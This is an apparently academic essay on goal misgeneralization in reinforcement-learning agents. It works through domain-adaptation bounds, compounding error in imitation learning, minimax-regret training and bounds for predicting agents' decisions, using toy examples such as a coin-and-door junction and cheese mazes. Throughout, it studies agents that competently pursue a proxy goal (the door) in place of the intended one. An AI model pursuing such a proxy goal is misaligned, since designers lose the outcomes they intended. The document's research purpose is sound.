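The HΔH-divergence, d, measures how much the training and deployment distributions differ on the sets of inputs where two hypotheses in H disagree. Each pair of hypotheses has one such set, and d is twice the largest absolute difference between a set's probability in training and in deployment. Ben-David and colleagues consider only these sets because finite samples don't give a reliable estimate of the largest difference over all possible sets of inputs. If H is not too rich, they can estimate d from unlabeled inputs.

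The last term, λ, is the sum of training error and deployment error for g, the hypothesis in H that minimizes this sum. If λ is large, no hypothesis in H does well in both settings, so training in one is poor preparation for the other.

The proof uses the triangle inequality. Write E(h, g) for the share of inputs on which h and g disagree. If two rules give different outputs for an input, any third rule must differ from at least one of them. This gives three steps:

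1. E_dep(h) ≤ E_dep(g) + E_dep(h, g), by the triangle inequality in deployment.
2. E_dep(h, g) ≤ E_train(h, g) + ½d, by the definition of d.
3. E_train(h, g) ≤ E_train(h) + E_train(g), by the triangle inequality in training.

Putting them together leaves E_train(h) + ½d, plus the two errors of g, which add up to λ.

Anyone who estimates d from samples has to add a term for sampling error. With m unlabelled inputs from each distribution, it is

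4 × √((2v × log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m)

where δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails and v is the VC dimension, a measure of how rich H is. At the junction with the fixed door, v is 2. For δ = 5%, the term is about 0.26 with 10,000 levels and 0.03 with a million. The calculations below use the true probabilities and leave it out.

### The bound at the junction

With the door fixed on the right, there are two views and four hypotheses: turn toward the coin, turn away from it, always turn right (the door-follower) and always turn left (the door-avoider). The coin-follower and the door-follower disagree when the coin is on the left, which happens in 1% of training levels and 50% of deployment levels. No other pair gives a larger difference, so ½d is 0.49. The coin-follower never errs, so λ is 0. For the door-follower, the bound is

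0.01 + 0.49 + 0 = 0.50

which is exactly its deployment error. Every step of the proof is an equality in this case.

If the coin is always on the side away from the door in deployment, ½d is 0.99 and the bound for the door-follower is 0.01 + 0.99 + 0 = 1. Its error is also 1, since it misses the coin every time, while the random turner still finds it in half the levels. So the bound still holds when an agent competently pursues the wrong goal.

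However, the bound allows for the worst case with almost every policy. The table uses the earlier case where the coin is on the right in 50% of deployment levels, and adds a coin-following policy that randomly turns the wrong way 1% of the time.

| Policy | Training error | Bound | Deployment error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-follower | 0 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Coin-follower with 1% random slips | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
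| Door-follower | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Random turner | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

The door-follower and the coin-follower that slips have the same training error and the same bound, but one errs 50 times as often as the other in deployment. If the coin and the door were always together in training, even the perfect coin-follower would have the same bound as the door-follower, 0 + 0.50 + 0. The bound would still hold because bounds of this kind don't need the two distributions to share their support, as *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) points out.

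### Where the failure appears in the bound

At the junction, λ is zero only because we took X to be the full view. If X is just the door's side, the inputs don't change, so d is 0. The best available rule is then to go to the door, which has an error of 0.01 in training and 0.50 in deployment, so λ is their sum, 0.51. The bound for the door-follower is 0.01 + 0 + 0.51 = 0.52, slightly above its true deployment error of 0.50. The failure therefore appears in d if we treat the change as covariate shift and in λ if we treat it as concept shift.

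A simpler bound from Ben-David and colleagues makes this division cleaner by adding to the source error one term for the change in the inputs and another for the change in P(Y|X). In *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024), the input term is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of inputs. For the door-follower, the bound is 0.01 + 0.49 + 0 = 0.50 with the full view and 0.01 + 0 + 0.49 = 0.50 with the door alone.

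The two readings are not equally useful before deployment, because designers can estimate d from unlabelled levels but can't calculate λ without knowing the correct outputs in deployment. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) tabulates the bounds in this field, and most contain a term that nobody can estimate from the available data.

An algorithm that makes the measurable terms small can therefore increase the deployment error. Some algorithms look for an internal representation that predicts the training labels well and has a similar distribution in training and deployment. At the junction, representing only the door's side gives a training error of 0.01 and a divergence d of 0. Representing only the coin's side gives a training error of 0, but ½d is 0.49. An algorithm that minimised the sum of the training error and ½d would keep the door and discard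 the coin, because it can't measure λ, which is 0.51 for the door and 0 for the coin. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* gives a small example in which the objective of many such algorithms is minimised but the deployment error is arbitrarily bad.

### Equal errors, different outcomes

Each level of the junction involves one decision, so the agent loses the coin exactly when it takes a wrong turn. In longer tasks, a wrong decision and a lost coin can be separate events. For example, an agent might start in cell 1 of a 20-cell corridor. In most levels the coin is at the far end, where an agent that keeps running will collect it, but in this level it hangs above cell 10 and the agent has to jump to reach it. The episode ends when the agent takes the coin, which earns a reward of 1, or runs out of the far end.

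A coin-seeker moves right nine times and then jumps. We can compare two other agents with it on the ten states it visits, as designers might do with recorded demonstrations:

- The runner always moves right. It is correct in cells 1 to 9 and wrong in cell 10, so its error is 10%.
- The dawdler acts like the coin-seeker, except that at each step it pauses with probability 10%. Its error is also 10%.

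The runner earns 0 because it never takes the coin, while the dawdler always takes it and earns 1, in about 11 steps on average instead of 10. If the corridor were longer and the coin were above cell 100, the runner's error on the coin-seeker's states would be only 1%, but the runner would still earn 0.

The runner looks worse when tested on the states it visits. From cell 11 onward the correct action is to turn back, so it errs in every cell from 10 to 20, which is 11 steps out of 20, or 55%. The dawdler's error on its own states is still 10%. But even this measure can rank agents wrongly. An agent that paused 60% of the time would err more often than the runner and would still get the coin after about 25 steps.

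Designers can't always avoid the problem by demanding perfect imitation, because some learners cannot copy an expert everywhere. A robot, for example, may perceive or move differently from a person. Such a learner has to make some mistakes, and *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that it therefore needs to interact with its environment. The learner's error on the demonstrations doesn't show whether its mistakes are like the runner's or like the dawdler's.

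### Errors that lead to more errors

The gap between an expert's states and the learner's own is a familiar problem in imitation learning, where a model learns to reproduce an expert's actions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, point out that a learned policy influences the inputs it will meet later, so ordinary guarantees for prediction don't apply. Their bound concerns a task of T steps in which each step costs between 0 and 1. If a policy's average error on the expert's states is ε, then

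total cost of the policy ≤ total cost of the expert + T²ε

The square comes from compounding error, in which a mistake can happen at any of the T steps and, in the worst case, every later step goes wrong too.

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note that the bound is tight and quote a formula by Kääriäinen for a model that predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. By this formula, a model that errs 1% of the time when given the correct previous item makes about 29 mistakes in a sequence of 100 when it has to rely on its own previous outputs instead.

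We apply the bound to the corridor with T = 20, counting each wrong action as one mistake. The coin-seeker finishes after 10 steps, and we count no mistakes after that. On the states the coin-seeker visits, the runner and the dawdler each have an average error of 1/20 over the 20 steps, so the bound for each is 20² × 1/20 = 20 mistakes. The runner makes 11 and the dawdler about one. If the coin were above cell 1, the runner would be wrong at all 20 steps, which equals the bound.

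Ross and colleagues also give a bound that uses the error on the policy's own states:

total cost of the policy ≤ total cost of the expert + uTε

Here u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. In the corridor u is 1, because the coin-seeker would make no further mistakes after taking over. The runner's error on its own states is 0.55, so the bound is 1 × 20 × 0.55 = 11 mistakes, exactly the number the runner makes.

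Ross and colleagues propose an algorithm called DAgger to lower this error. The learner acts, the expert gives the correct action for each state the learner reaches, and the learner trains again with these answers added to its data. In the corridor with the coin above cell 10, the expert would answer "turn back" for every cell beyond it, which contradicts the runner's policy. But if the coin were at the far end of every training corridor, the runner would make no mistakes in training and the expert would have nothing to correct. DAgger addresses the change in states caused by the learner's own actions, but not a change in the levels.

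The runner's failure also differs from the usual account of compounding error, in which a small slip takes the learner into unfamiliar states where it no longer knows what to do. Beyond cell 10, the runner still moves competently toward the far end, which is why it loses the coin. If the coin-seeker took over just after the runner had passed the coin, it could step back and take it.

How badly errors compound depends on whether actions are discrete or continuous. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites a result by Foster and colleagues that, with discrete actions, a different training loss can remove the harmful dependence on task length. For continuous actions, such as those of a robot arm, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that error can grow exponentially with task length,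 even when the expert's actions are easy to learn on the states the expert visits. All these results measure departures from an expert, whether or not the departures serve another goal.

The same dependence on the policy arises when developers train language models on human preferences. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, calls it "the alignment analogue of covariate shift". People compare responses from one version of a model, and a reward model learns to predict their preferences. Training against that reward model then changes the responses, so the reward model has to score kinds of response that were rare in its training data. If it scores them inaccurately, the training signal is wrong, which is a different failure from goal misgeneralization.

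### Replacing error with lost return

A natural reply is that the corridor only shows that we measured the wrong thing. If designers care about the coin, they can bound the loss of coins instead of the number of wrong actions. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, make this possible by extending the theory to other losses. A loss is a number that measures how far one output is from another. Writing L_train(h, h′) and L_dep(h, h′) for the average loss between two hypotheses, they define the discrepancy as

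disc = the largest value of |L_train(h, h′) − L_dep(h, h′)| over all pairs in H

If the loss is 1 for different outputs and 0 for equal ones, this is half the HΔH-divergence. The general bound requires a symmetric loss that satisfies the triangle inequality.

Lost return satisfies both conditions if we treat a whole level as the input and the return as the output. Each policy then becomes a rule that assigns an expected return to every level, and the loss between two policies is the absolute difference between their returns. The loss between a policy and the best possible one is its regret. If H contains a policy that is best in every level, their result becomes

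average regret in deployment ≤ average regret in training + disc

They also give an even simpler bound, which requires only that the loss lie between 0 and some maximum M. The average loss can then change by at most M times the sum of the absolute changes in probability, though they note that this bound is often too loose to be informative.

Suppose the coin is above cell 10 in 1% of training corridors and 50% of deployment corridors, and at the far end in the rest. The runner's average regret is 0.01 in training and 0.50 in deployment, while the dawdler's is 0 in both. The discrepancy is 0.49, so the bound for the runner is again exact. Using return instead of error therefore removes the false equality between the runner and the dawdler, but not the other difficulties.

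If the coin is never above cell 10 in training, the training data don't cover half of the deployment levels. Mansour and colleagues consider weighting the training examples unequally to make the training sample more like the deployment sample. They show that if two hypotheses disagree on every input in a set that has no training examples, no choice of weights can bring the discrepancy below that set's share of deployment inputs. In the corridor that share is 0.5, so the bound for an agent with no regret in training would be at least 0.5, whether the agent was a runner or a coin-seeker.

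The bound is also loose because the discrepancy is computed for the worst pair of policies in H, even if the agent is neither of them. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (Wang and Mao, 2024) describes newer bounds that fix one member of the pair as the hypothesis under examination, but still take the worst case over the other. This doesn't help with the coin-follower at the junction, because the door-follower is still in H and the difference between them is 0.49.

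We could also compare the coin-follower only with policies whose training error is below 1%, a technique related to the localization that Wang and Mao use to sharpen their bounds. This would exclude the door-follower and lower the bound for the coin-follower to 0. The improvement depends on the 1% of training levels that separate the coin from the door. Without them, both policies would have zero training error, and no threshold could exclude the door-follower.

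Even an exact bound on lost return doesn't show which outcome an agent pursues. In deployment, the random turner loses as much as the door-follower, although it isn't heading for the door. In a corridor with the coin above cell 10, an agent that stood still forever would lose as much as the runner, but it would never reach the far end. Designers who suspected that the agent was pursuing the door could apply the bound to the share of levels in which it misses the door. The door-follower never misses it, in training or deployment, but the bound would again be 0 + 0.49 + 0, so the designers couldn't tell from it whether the agent keeps its skill at reaching doors.

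### What the training data cannot settle

These bounds apply to any hypothesis, however a learner arrives at it, so a cleverer learner might do better than they suggest, for example by studying unlabelled inputs from deployment before choosing a policy. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) examines what such a learner can achieve under three assumptions: the HΔH-divergence is small, λ is small, and the change is a covariate shift. The bound already shows that the first two are enough together. The paper proves that covariate shift can't replace either of them, whatever algorithm the learner uses.

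One of their examples places inputs at equal intervals along a line. The training inputs are the odd-numbered points, all labeled 0, and the deployment inputs are the even-numbered points, all labeled 1. Each hypothesis assigns 1 to everything left of some threshold and 0 to everything else. The odd and even points are so closely interleaved that the divergence is tiny. No point has two different labels, so P(Y|X) never changes and this is a covariate shift. Yet a learner that fits the training data will mislabel nearly every deployment point. The bound permits this because λ is almost 1.

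The proof extends the result to every learner by using two possible labellings of the deployment inputs. Both agree with all the training data, so the learner can't tell which is correct, but they give opposite labels to every deployment input. Whatever labels the learner chooses, its error rates under the two labellings add up to 1, so it will be wrong at least half the time under at least one of them.

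The same argument applies at the junction. Suppose the coin is on the door's side in every training level and on the other side in every deployment level. One possible rule rewards reaching the coin, and another rewards reaching the door. The two rules agree in training but require opposite turns in deployment. Under either rule, the change is a covariate shift, and λ is 0 because a single policy can be right in every level. A learner with labelled training levels and unlabelled deployment levels still cannot tell whether the reward is for reaching the coin or the door.

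If 1% of training levels separate the two, the data do settle the matter, since a training set of about 460 levels has a 99% chance of including at least one such level. If only one level in a million separates them, a training set of 10,000 levels has a 99% chance of including none. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues make a similar point about their examples, which work just as well if the missing inputs have a very small probability in training instead of zero.

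They conclude that the assumption of covariate shift is "in a sense irrelevant" in this setting. It can't replace a small divergence or a small λ, and it adds nothing when both are small. Most documented cases of goal misgeneralization are covariate shifts if X is everything the agent observes, but no guarantee follows from classifying them that way.

Stronger assumptions give only limited help. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner add the assumption that some hypothesis in a small class is perfect in deployment, and strong assumptions about how the two distributions are related. The total number of examples a learner needs still grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. They also describe settings where most of these examples can be unlabelled inputs from deployment, which are often much easier to collect. The junction has at most four possible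 views, so a learner can soon see them all, but an agent that plays CoinRun from pixels has vastly more and will never see most of them in training.

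## Do bounds on regret or on behaviour say more?

A bound on regret is more informative than a bound on error if designers can train the agent in levels where the intended goal and the proxy goal conflict. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the right training objective then limits the agent's losses under any later mix of those levels. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider an observer who can't change the training and only wants to predict the agent's decisions after a shift. Their bounds aren't very informative unless the observer already knows something about the agent's goal. The calculations on the junction are again our own.

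### Distinguishing levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues give distinguishing levels an exact definition by comparing the best policies for the two goals:

- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal.
- A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best return for the intended goal. The number C sets how large a loss has to be to count.

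At the junction, levels with the coin on the right are non-distinguishing. Those with the coin on the left are C-distinguishing for any C below 1, because turning right in them loses the whole reward.

The words "at least one" matter when walls cut off the corner of a maze. Every policy is then equally good at reaching the corner, including one that avoids the cheese, so the level counts as distinguishing even though an agent that pursues the corner might still run into the cheese. If walls cut off the cheese instead, every policy is equally good for the intended goal, so the level is non-distinguishing. When C is above 0, some levels fit neither definition, because pursuing the proxy there leads to some regret on the intended goal but never more than C.

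In the proxy-distinguishing shift described earlier, α and β are the shares of C-distinguishing levels in training and deployment, respectively. All other levels must be non-distinguishing, and the reward stays fixed.

### Why a near-optimal policy can still fail

Standard reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest average return over the training levels. Because training time is limited, it usually stops at a policy close to the best one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues model this by assuming that training may produce any policy whose average return is within a tolerance ε of the best.

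Their first theorem applies when returns lie between 0 and 1. If α is no larger than ε, there is a policy with all of these properties:

- Its average return in training is within ε of the best.
- In deployment, no policy is better at pursuing the proxy goal.
- In deployment, its average return for the intended goal is more than β × C below the best.

The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly in every level. Where several policies are equally good for the proxy, the construction uses one that does badly on the intended goal. This policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α. In deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of the levels.

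With a tolerance of 0.01, the door-follower at the junction just qualifies, because its average return in training is 0.99, compared with 1 for the coin-follower. In deployment, the door-follower's average return is 0.5.

A tolerance of 0.005 would exclude the door-follower, but it would still allow policies that lose far more in deployment than in training. For example, a policy that always turns right when the coin is on the right, and turns right half of the time when the coin is on the left, loses 0.005 in training and 0.25 in deployment. Levels with the coin on the left are 50 times as common in deployment, so any loss confined to them becomes 50 times as large.

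The theorem shows that training can end in this failure, but not that it is likely to. A coin-follower that makes a mistake 1% of the time also has a training return of 0.99, and the theorem does not determine which of the two policies a learning method will find.

### Training against the worst case

Minimax expected regret is the training objective that avoids this problem. The aim is to find the policy whose highest expected regret, under any distribution over the possible levels, is as low as possible. It is as if an adversary studied the policy and then picked the levels where its regret is highest.

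Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove in their second theorem that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum has an average return within ε of the best under any deployment distribution over the same set of levels. They assume that the policy can observe which level it is in. One policy can then be optimal in every level, so the minimum worst-case regret is 0, and a policy within ε of that minimum has a worst-case regret of at most ε. The adversary could have chosen the deployment distribution, so the policy's regret in deployment can't exceed ε.

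At the junction, the adversary's best choice against the door-follower is to put the coin on the left in every level.

| Policy | Regret in training | Worst-case regret | Regret in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-follower | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin-follower with 1% random slips | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Door-follower | 0.01 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Random turner | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With a tolerance of 0.01, both coin-followers meet the new objective and the door-follower doesn't, whereas average return in training can't distinguish the door-follower from the coin-follower that slips. The guarantee is also far tighter than Ben-David and colleagues' bound on prediction error, which was 0.50 for both of those policies. The share α doesn't appear in the theorem, so the guarantee would be the same if only one training level in a million had the coin on the left, provided the adversary could still choose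 such levels.

A policy with low regret in every level must, by definition, have low regret in any mixture of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also show the converse, that a policy within ε of the best under every possible distribution must have a worst-case regret within ε of the minimum. So anyone who wants protection against every shift over these levels has to find a policy with near-minimal worst-case regret, whatever training method they use.

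They also allow for an imperfect adversary. If the adversary only finds distributions whose regret is within 0.05 of the worst, the guarantee at the junction weakens from 0.01 to 0.06.

The theorem doesn't depend on whether the shift is a covariate shift or a concept shift. A level also fixes how the environment responds to actions, so the set of levels could include some where the commands for left and right are swapped. The guarantee would cover a shift to those levels, but only because the policy is assumed to observe which kind of level it is in.

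### When the agent cannot see the level

If the agent can't see everything that matters, low regret in every level may be impossible. Suppose the door is fixed on the right and a wall hides the coin. A policy is then a probability p of turning right. Its regret is 1 − p in levels with the coin on the right and p in levels with the coin on the left. The adversary picks the level with the larger regret, so the best choice is p = 0.5, the random turner.

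As with stable predictors, this protection reduces performance if the coin is usually on the right. In the training levels, the random turner earns 0.49 less than the door-follower. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a version of their theorem for this situation, with an extra term for the difference between the lowest possible worst-case regret, here 0.5, and the lowest possible regret under the distribution in question, here 0.01. This difference equals the random turner's shortfall of 0.49. If the coin is on the left half of the time, both regrets are 0.5 and the extra term is zero.

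In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) describe how learning stalls once the agent has reached the lowest worst-case regret, because the adversary then presents only levels where regret cannot be reduced further. They propose a refined objective, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest could remove the extra term.

If some levels at the junction contain no coin, training against an adversary that minimises the agent's return gives no basis for choosing between policies. Every policy has a return of 0 in those levels, so they all have the same worst-case return. Regret in those levels is also 0, so an adversary that maximises regret ignores them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried minimising return in two of their environments, and the agents failed even in ordinary levels. In one of the two, mazes with unreachable cheese usually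 made up about 80% of the adversary's collection, compared with about 18% of the ordinary training levels.

### What the guarantee assumes

Designers don't have to know the proxy goal or which levels are distinguishing. This is a major advantage over testing for a proxy that someone has guessed. But designers must be able to train in distinguishing levels once the adversary has found them, and the reward in those levels must be reliable.

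The first condition rules out differences that designers can't reproduce before deployment. A simulator can move a piece of cheese, but it may not be able to simulate a major war that would convince an agent. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) studies minimax regret for ordinary prediction, where the possible test distributions are reweightings of the training distribution and so can't include new situations. The regret guarantee for agents covers new situations only to the extent that the adversary can create new levels.

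The second condition is hard to meet because distinguishing levels are unusual, and designers may not have thought about them when they wrote the reward. If the program at the junction mistakenly gave the reward at the door whenever the coin was on the left, the adversary would calculate regret from that mistaken reward. The door-follower would then have no regret, and the training method would offer no protection.

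### Tests in three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three programs that generate 13-by-13 mazes, adapted from tasks by Langosco and colleagues. The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% as baselines. They tested the trained agents on distinguishing levels, so β was close to 1.

| Environment | Usual training level | Distinguishing level | Share needed by ordinary training |
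|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese elsewhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish in the same place | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

Ordinary training here means domain randomization, which samples new levels from a fixed distribution. When the shares were smaller than those in the table, this training produced agents that went to the corner or the dish, or collected too many keys.

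Langosco and colleagues found that 2% was enough to improve results greatly in CoinRun, so the necessary share varies a lot between tasks. The share also depends on what the agent's input emphasises. In Cheese on a Dish, the input recorded the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once, which encouraged the agent to rely on the dish. When the input recorded each position once, ordinary training was fairly robust even with very few distinguishing levels. The first theorem can't predict this because it doesn't account for the learning method's biases.

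Longer training helped somewhat, as we would expect from the theorem if more training means a smaller tolerance. In Cheese on a Dish, when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, ordinary training gradually stopped producing the failure after 200 million steps. When the share was smaller, ordinary training did not do as well in 1.5 billion steps as most of the regret-based methods did in 200 million.

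Two regret-based methods served as the adversary. Robust prioritized level replay stores 4,096 levels. It samples new levels from the training distribution, estimates the agent's regret in them and keeps those with the highest estimates for further training. ACCEL also makes small random changes to stored levels, such as moving a wall, and estimates the agent's regret in the edited levels. In the main experiments, these edits could produce variants of a distinguishing level but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

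Both methods need the best possible return in a level, which is usually unknown. One estimator used the highest return the agent had achieved in that level. The other calculated the true maximum from the maze, which is rarely possible in practice.

The regret-based methods generally needed fewer distinguishing levels than ordinary training. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them succeeded when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training needed 10%. ACCEL with the exact estimator was robust in all three environments, even with one distinguishing level in 100,000. With none, it failed unless the edits could create distinguishing levels. In the two cheese environments, the regret-based methods took about 80 minutes per run instead of 40.

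The exception was Keys and Chests with the estimator based on past returns, where ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. This is probably because an agent seldom opens all the chests by chance when there are only three. Its best return so far is then well below the true maximum, so its estimated regret is small and the adversary passes over the levels that matter.

So the guarantee holds for policies that the training methods don't always find. Abdel Sadek and colleagues looked more closely at Cheese in the Corner by moving the cheese to 122 different positions in one maze. Agents trained with the more advanced methods reached the cheese in more of the positions, but some still had blind spots where they missed it. To rely on the theorem, a designer would have to know that the agent had no blind spots, and there are usually far too many levels to check one by one.

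### Predicting decisions from training behaviour

Bellot and colleagues instead assume an observer who knows how each available decision turns out in training, including its utility, a number between 0 and 1. The observer can know this only if the agent tries every decision at least occasionally. The observer then asks which decisions the agent might prefer after a shift.

They assume that the agent acts as if it maximised expected utility according to some causal model of its environment, but they don't claim that it contains this model as a separate part. They also assume that the agent is grounded, meaning its model correctly predicts the outcomes of each decision in training. Richens and Everitt could recover a causal model from an agent's policies under many shifts, but an observer with data from one environment usually can't, because many causal models fit the same data.

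For two decisions, the preference gap is the difference in expected utility after the shift, according to the agent's own model:

gap of d over d* = expected utility of d − expected utility of d*

The gap lies between −1 and 1, and a positive gap means the agent prefers d to d*. The observer doesn't know the agent's model, so they use the smallest gap under any model that fits the training data. If that gap is above 0, the agent would never choose d*. Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision in this way, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one.

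Their main example is a medical system that chooses between treatments A and B. A patient's outcome is either good or bad, and it also depends on blood pressure, which has two possible states. In training, 40% of patients are in the first state. Treatment B works for all of them and treatment A for half. Among the other 60%, each treatment works for a third. After deployment, every patient also takes a second drug that puts their blood pressure in the first state.

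The system will not necessarily choose B now, because hidden traits may influence both a patient's blood pressure and the response to treatment. Patients whose blood pressure results from a drug may therefore respond differently from those who have it naturally. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that agree exactly on the training data. In one, the second drug leads to good outcomes for 80% of patients with B and 20% with A, so a system with this model would choose B. In the other, the figures are 40% with B and 80% with A, so the system would choose A.

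The bound follows from asking what the training data settle. For the 40% already in the first state, the drug changes nothing, so B works for all of them and A for half. For the remaining 60%, the data say nothing about treatment after the drug has changed their blood pressure. In the worst case for B, none of these patients do well with B and all of them do well with A:

smallest gap of B over A = 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4

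In the worst case for A, the positions are reversed:

smallest gap of A over B = 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8

Neither number is above 0, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. The observer could rule one out only if the other's known advantage exceeded the share of patients whose response is unknown. If the treatments worked as before but more than two thirds of the training patients were in the first state, the observer could rule out A. At 70%, for example, B would beat A by at least 0.7 − (0.35 + 0.3) = 0.05.

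### When the agent may have a proxy goal

So far the agent's utility has been the one the observer sees. Bellot and colleagues then suppose that the medical system has learned a proxy for a good outcome that only resembles the intended one. The observer knows only that when the true outcome is good, it is also good under the proxy at least 90% of the time, whatever the treatment and the blood pressure.

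| What the observer assumes | Smallest gap of B over A | Smallest gap of A over B |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's utility is the observed one | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The agent has a proxy that agrees on at least 90% of good outcomes | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| The agent has a proxy, and nothing more | −1 | −1 |

The first number in the middle row comes from the patients for whom B is known to work. They are 40% of the total, and the proxy agrees about at least 90% of them, which gives 0.36. In the worst case, every other patient counts in A's favour under the proxy, so the smallest gap is 0.36 − 1 = −0.64. The second number is 0.9 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.82. If nothing is known about the agreement, the bound is −1, the lowest possible value, so the observer has learned nothing from the training data.

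Bellot and colleagues conclude that useful bounds are possible in principle if the proxy is sufficiently constrained. Their constraint, however, can never rule out a decision. The bound is a probability minus 1, so it can't rise above 0 even if the agreement is perfect. This is because the constraint covers only good outcomes, so a proxy that also counts bad outcomes as good would satisfy it. If the observer also knew that the proxy counts at most 10% of bad outcomes as good, then by our calculation the smallest gap of B over A would rise from −0.64 to −0.46, and the other number would stay at −0.82.

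For example, consider a door-follower at the junction with the fixed door, where someone has moved the coin to the left in every level and the agent sees it there. If the observer assumes only that the agent wants the coin and is grounded, the smallest gap of turning left over turning right is 0.01 − 0.99 = −0.98. This is because the coin was on the left in only 1% of training levels, and the agent might believe that moving it in the other 99% leaves the reward on the right.

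That would be an odd belief, and an observer could exclude it by assuming more about causes. Bellot and colleagues show that such assumptions tighten the bounds. If the observer knows that the agent believes the reward depends only on its turn and the coin's side, the gap is exactly 1 and the observer concludes that the agent won't turn right. But the door-follower does turn right. The prediction is wrong because the agent's utility isn't the one the observer assumed.

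The prediction still fails if we allow for a proxy. When the coin is on the left and an agent turns left, the true outcome is good but the agent has not reached the door. The coin and the door agree 0% of the time in this situation, so the smallest gap is −1. They are on the same side in 99% of training levels, but this doesn't change the result, because the bound depends on their agreement in the situation that the shift makes common. An observer who watched only the door-follower's own turns would even see perfect agreement, since the door-follower reaches the door every time it gets the coin.

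### How much the observer must know about the shift

These bounds also require a precisely specified shift, such as a drug that sets everyone's blood pressure to a fixed value. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent knows which mechanisms will change but not how, the smallest gap is −1 for every pair of decisions. The observer therefore can't rule out any decision when the shift is unspecified, however much training data they have and even if the agent's utility is the observed one.

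Knowing something about deployment helps. Suppose the medical system moves to an older population, where 90% of patients are in the first blood-pressure state instead of 40%. The observer and the system know this share but not why it has changed. For patients in that state, the gap of B over A is now at least −0.55, while the gap of A over B can still be as low as −1. Observing the agent in more environments can also help. If some of them already fix part of what the shift will fix, the combined bounds are at least as tight as those from the original environment alone.

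Other relaxations make prediction harder. If an agent's beliefs only approximate the training data, with an error of up to 0.1 in total variation distance, the original bounds of −0.4 and −0.8 fall to about −0.55 and −0.88. If an agent fails to notice small differences in utility, the observer cannot rule anything out unless the smallest gap exceeds some threshold above 0. All these calculations assume unlimited data and an environment without feedback loops.

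### Loss, behaviour and goals

The regret guarantee limits how much of the intended reward an agent loses, whatever proxy it might otherwise have learned. The behavioural bounds limit which decisions an agent could prefer, and they apply to any agent that fits the assumptions, even one that does badly by the designers' standards. Designers who control the training can use the regret guarantee without guessing the proxy. Someone given a finished agent that they can't test in new levels can use only the behavioural bounds, and needs to know a good deal about the proxy before these rule out any decisions.

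Neither kind of bound identifies the goal that the agent has learned. If every coin in the set of levels is shiny and nothing else is, an agent that seeks shiny things has zero regret on all of those levels, just like one that seeks coins. The regret guarantee is correct for both agents, but it doesn't cover a deployment level outside the set, such as one with a shiny button opposite a dull coin.

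Correctly predicting an agent's behaviour also doesn't show which goal it has, because an agent that can't see the coin may turn right whether its goal is the coin or the door. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) finds a similar ambiguity in agents' models of their environment. For an agent that is competent at only some goals, the paper constructs an alternative model of the environment under which the same policy performs equally well, so the policy alone isn't enough to identify how the environment works.

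An agent's choices in training can still reveal something about its goal. The bounds of Bellot and colleagues use the outcome of each decision but not how often the agent made it. If the door-follower turns right in all of the 100 or so training levels with the coin on the left, an observer who looks at those levels separately can see that it isn't simply pursuing a coin in plain view. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to infer rewards from choices in this way, but their methods would help here only if training contained some distinguishing levels.

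## Do methods built for each category prevent or detect the failure?

Covariate shift and label shift each have a standard correction, and both corrections work at the junction if the coin is sometimes on the left in training. The remedy with the best evidence is to add a few training levels in which the proxy fails, and neither correction explains why it works. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs have so far been poor at detecting the failure in deployment. The calculations for the junction are again our own.

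### Weighting the training levels

The usual correction for covariate shift is the reweighting of training examples mentioned earlier, known as importance weighting:

weight(x) = P_dep(x) / P_train(x)

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, give the reason this works. For any quantity f, the training probability cancels, and the weighted average over training equals the plain average over deployment:

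Σ P_train(x) × weight(x) × f(x) = Σ P_dep(x) × f(x)

If f is a policy's error, the correct output for each input must also be the same in both settings, as it is by definition under covariate shift.

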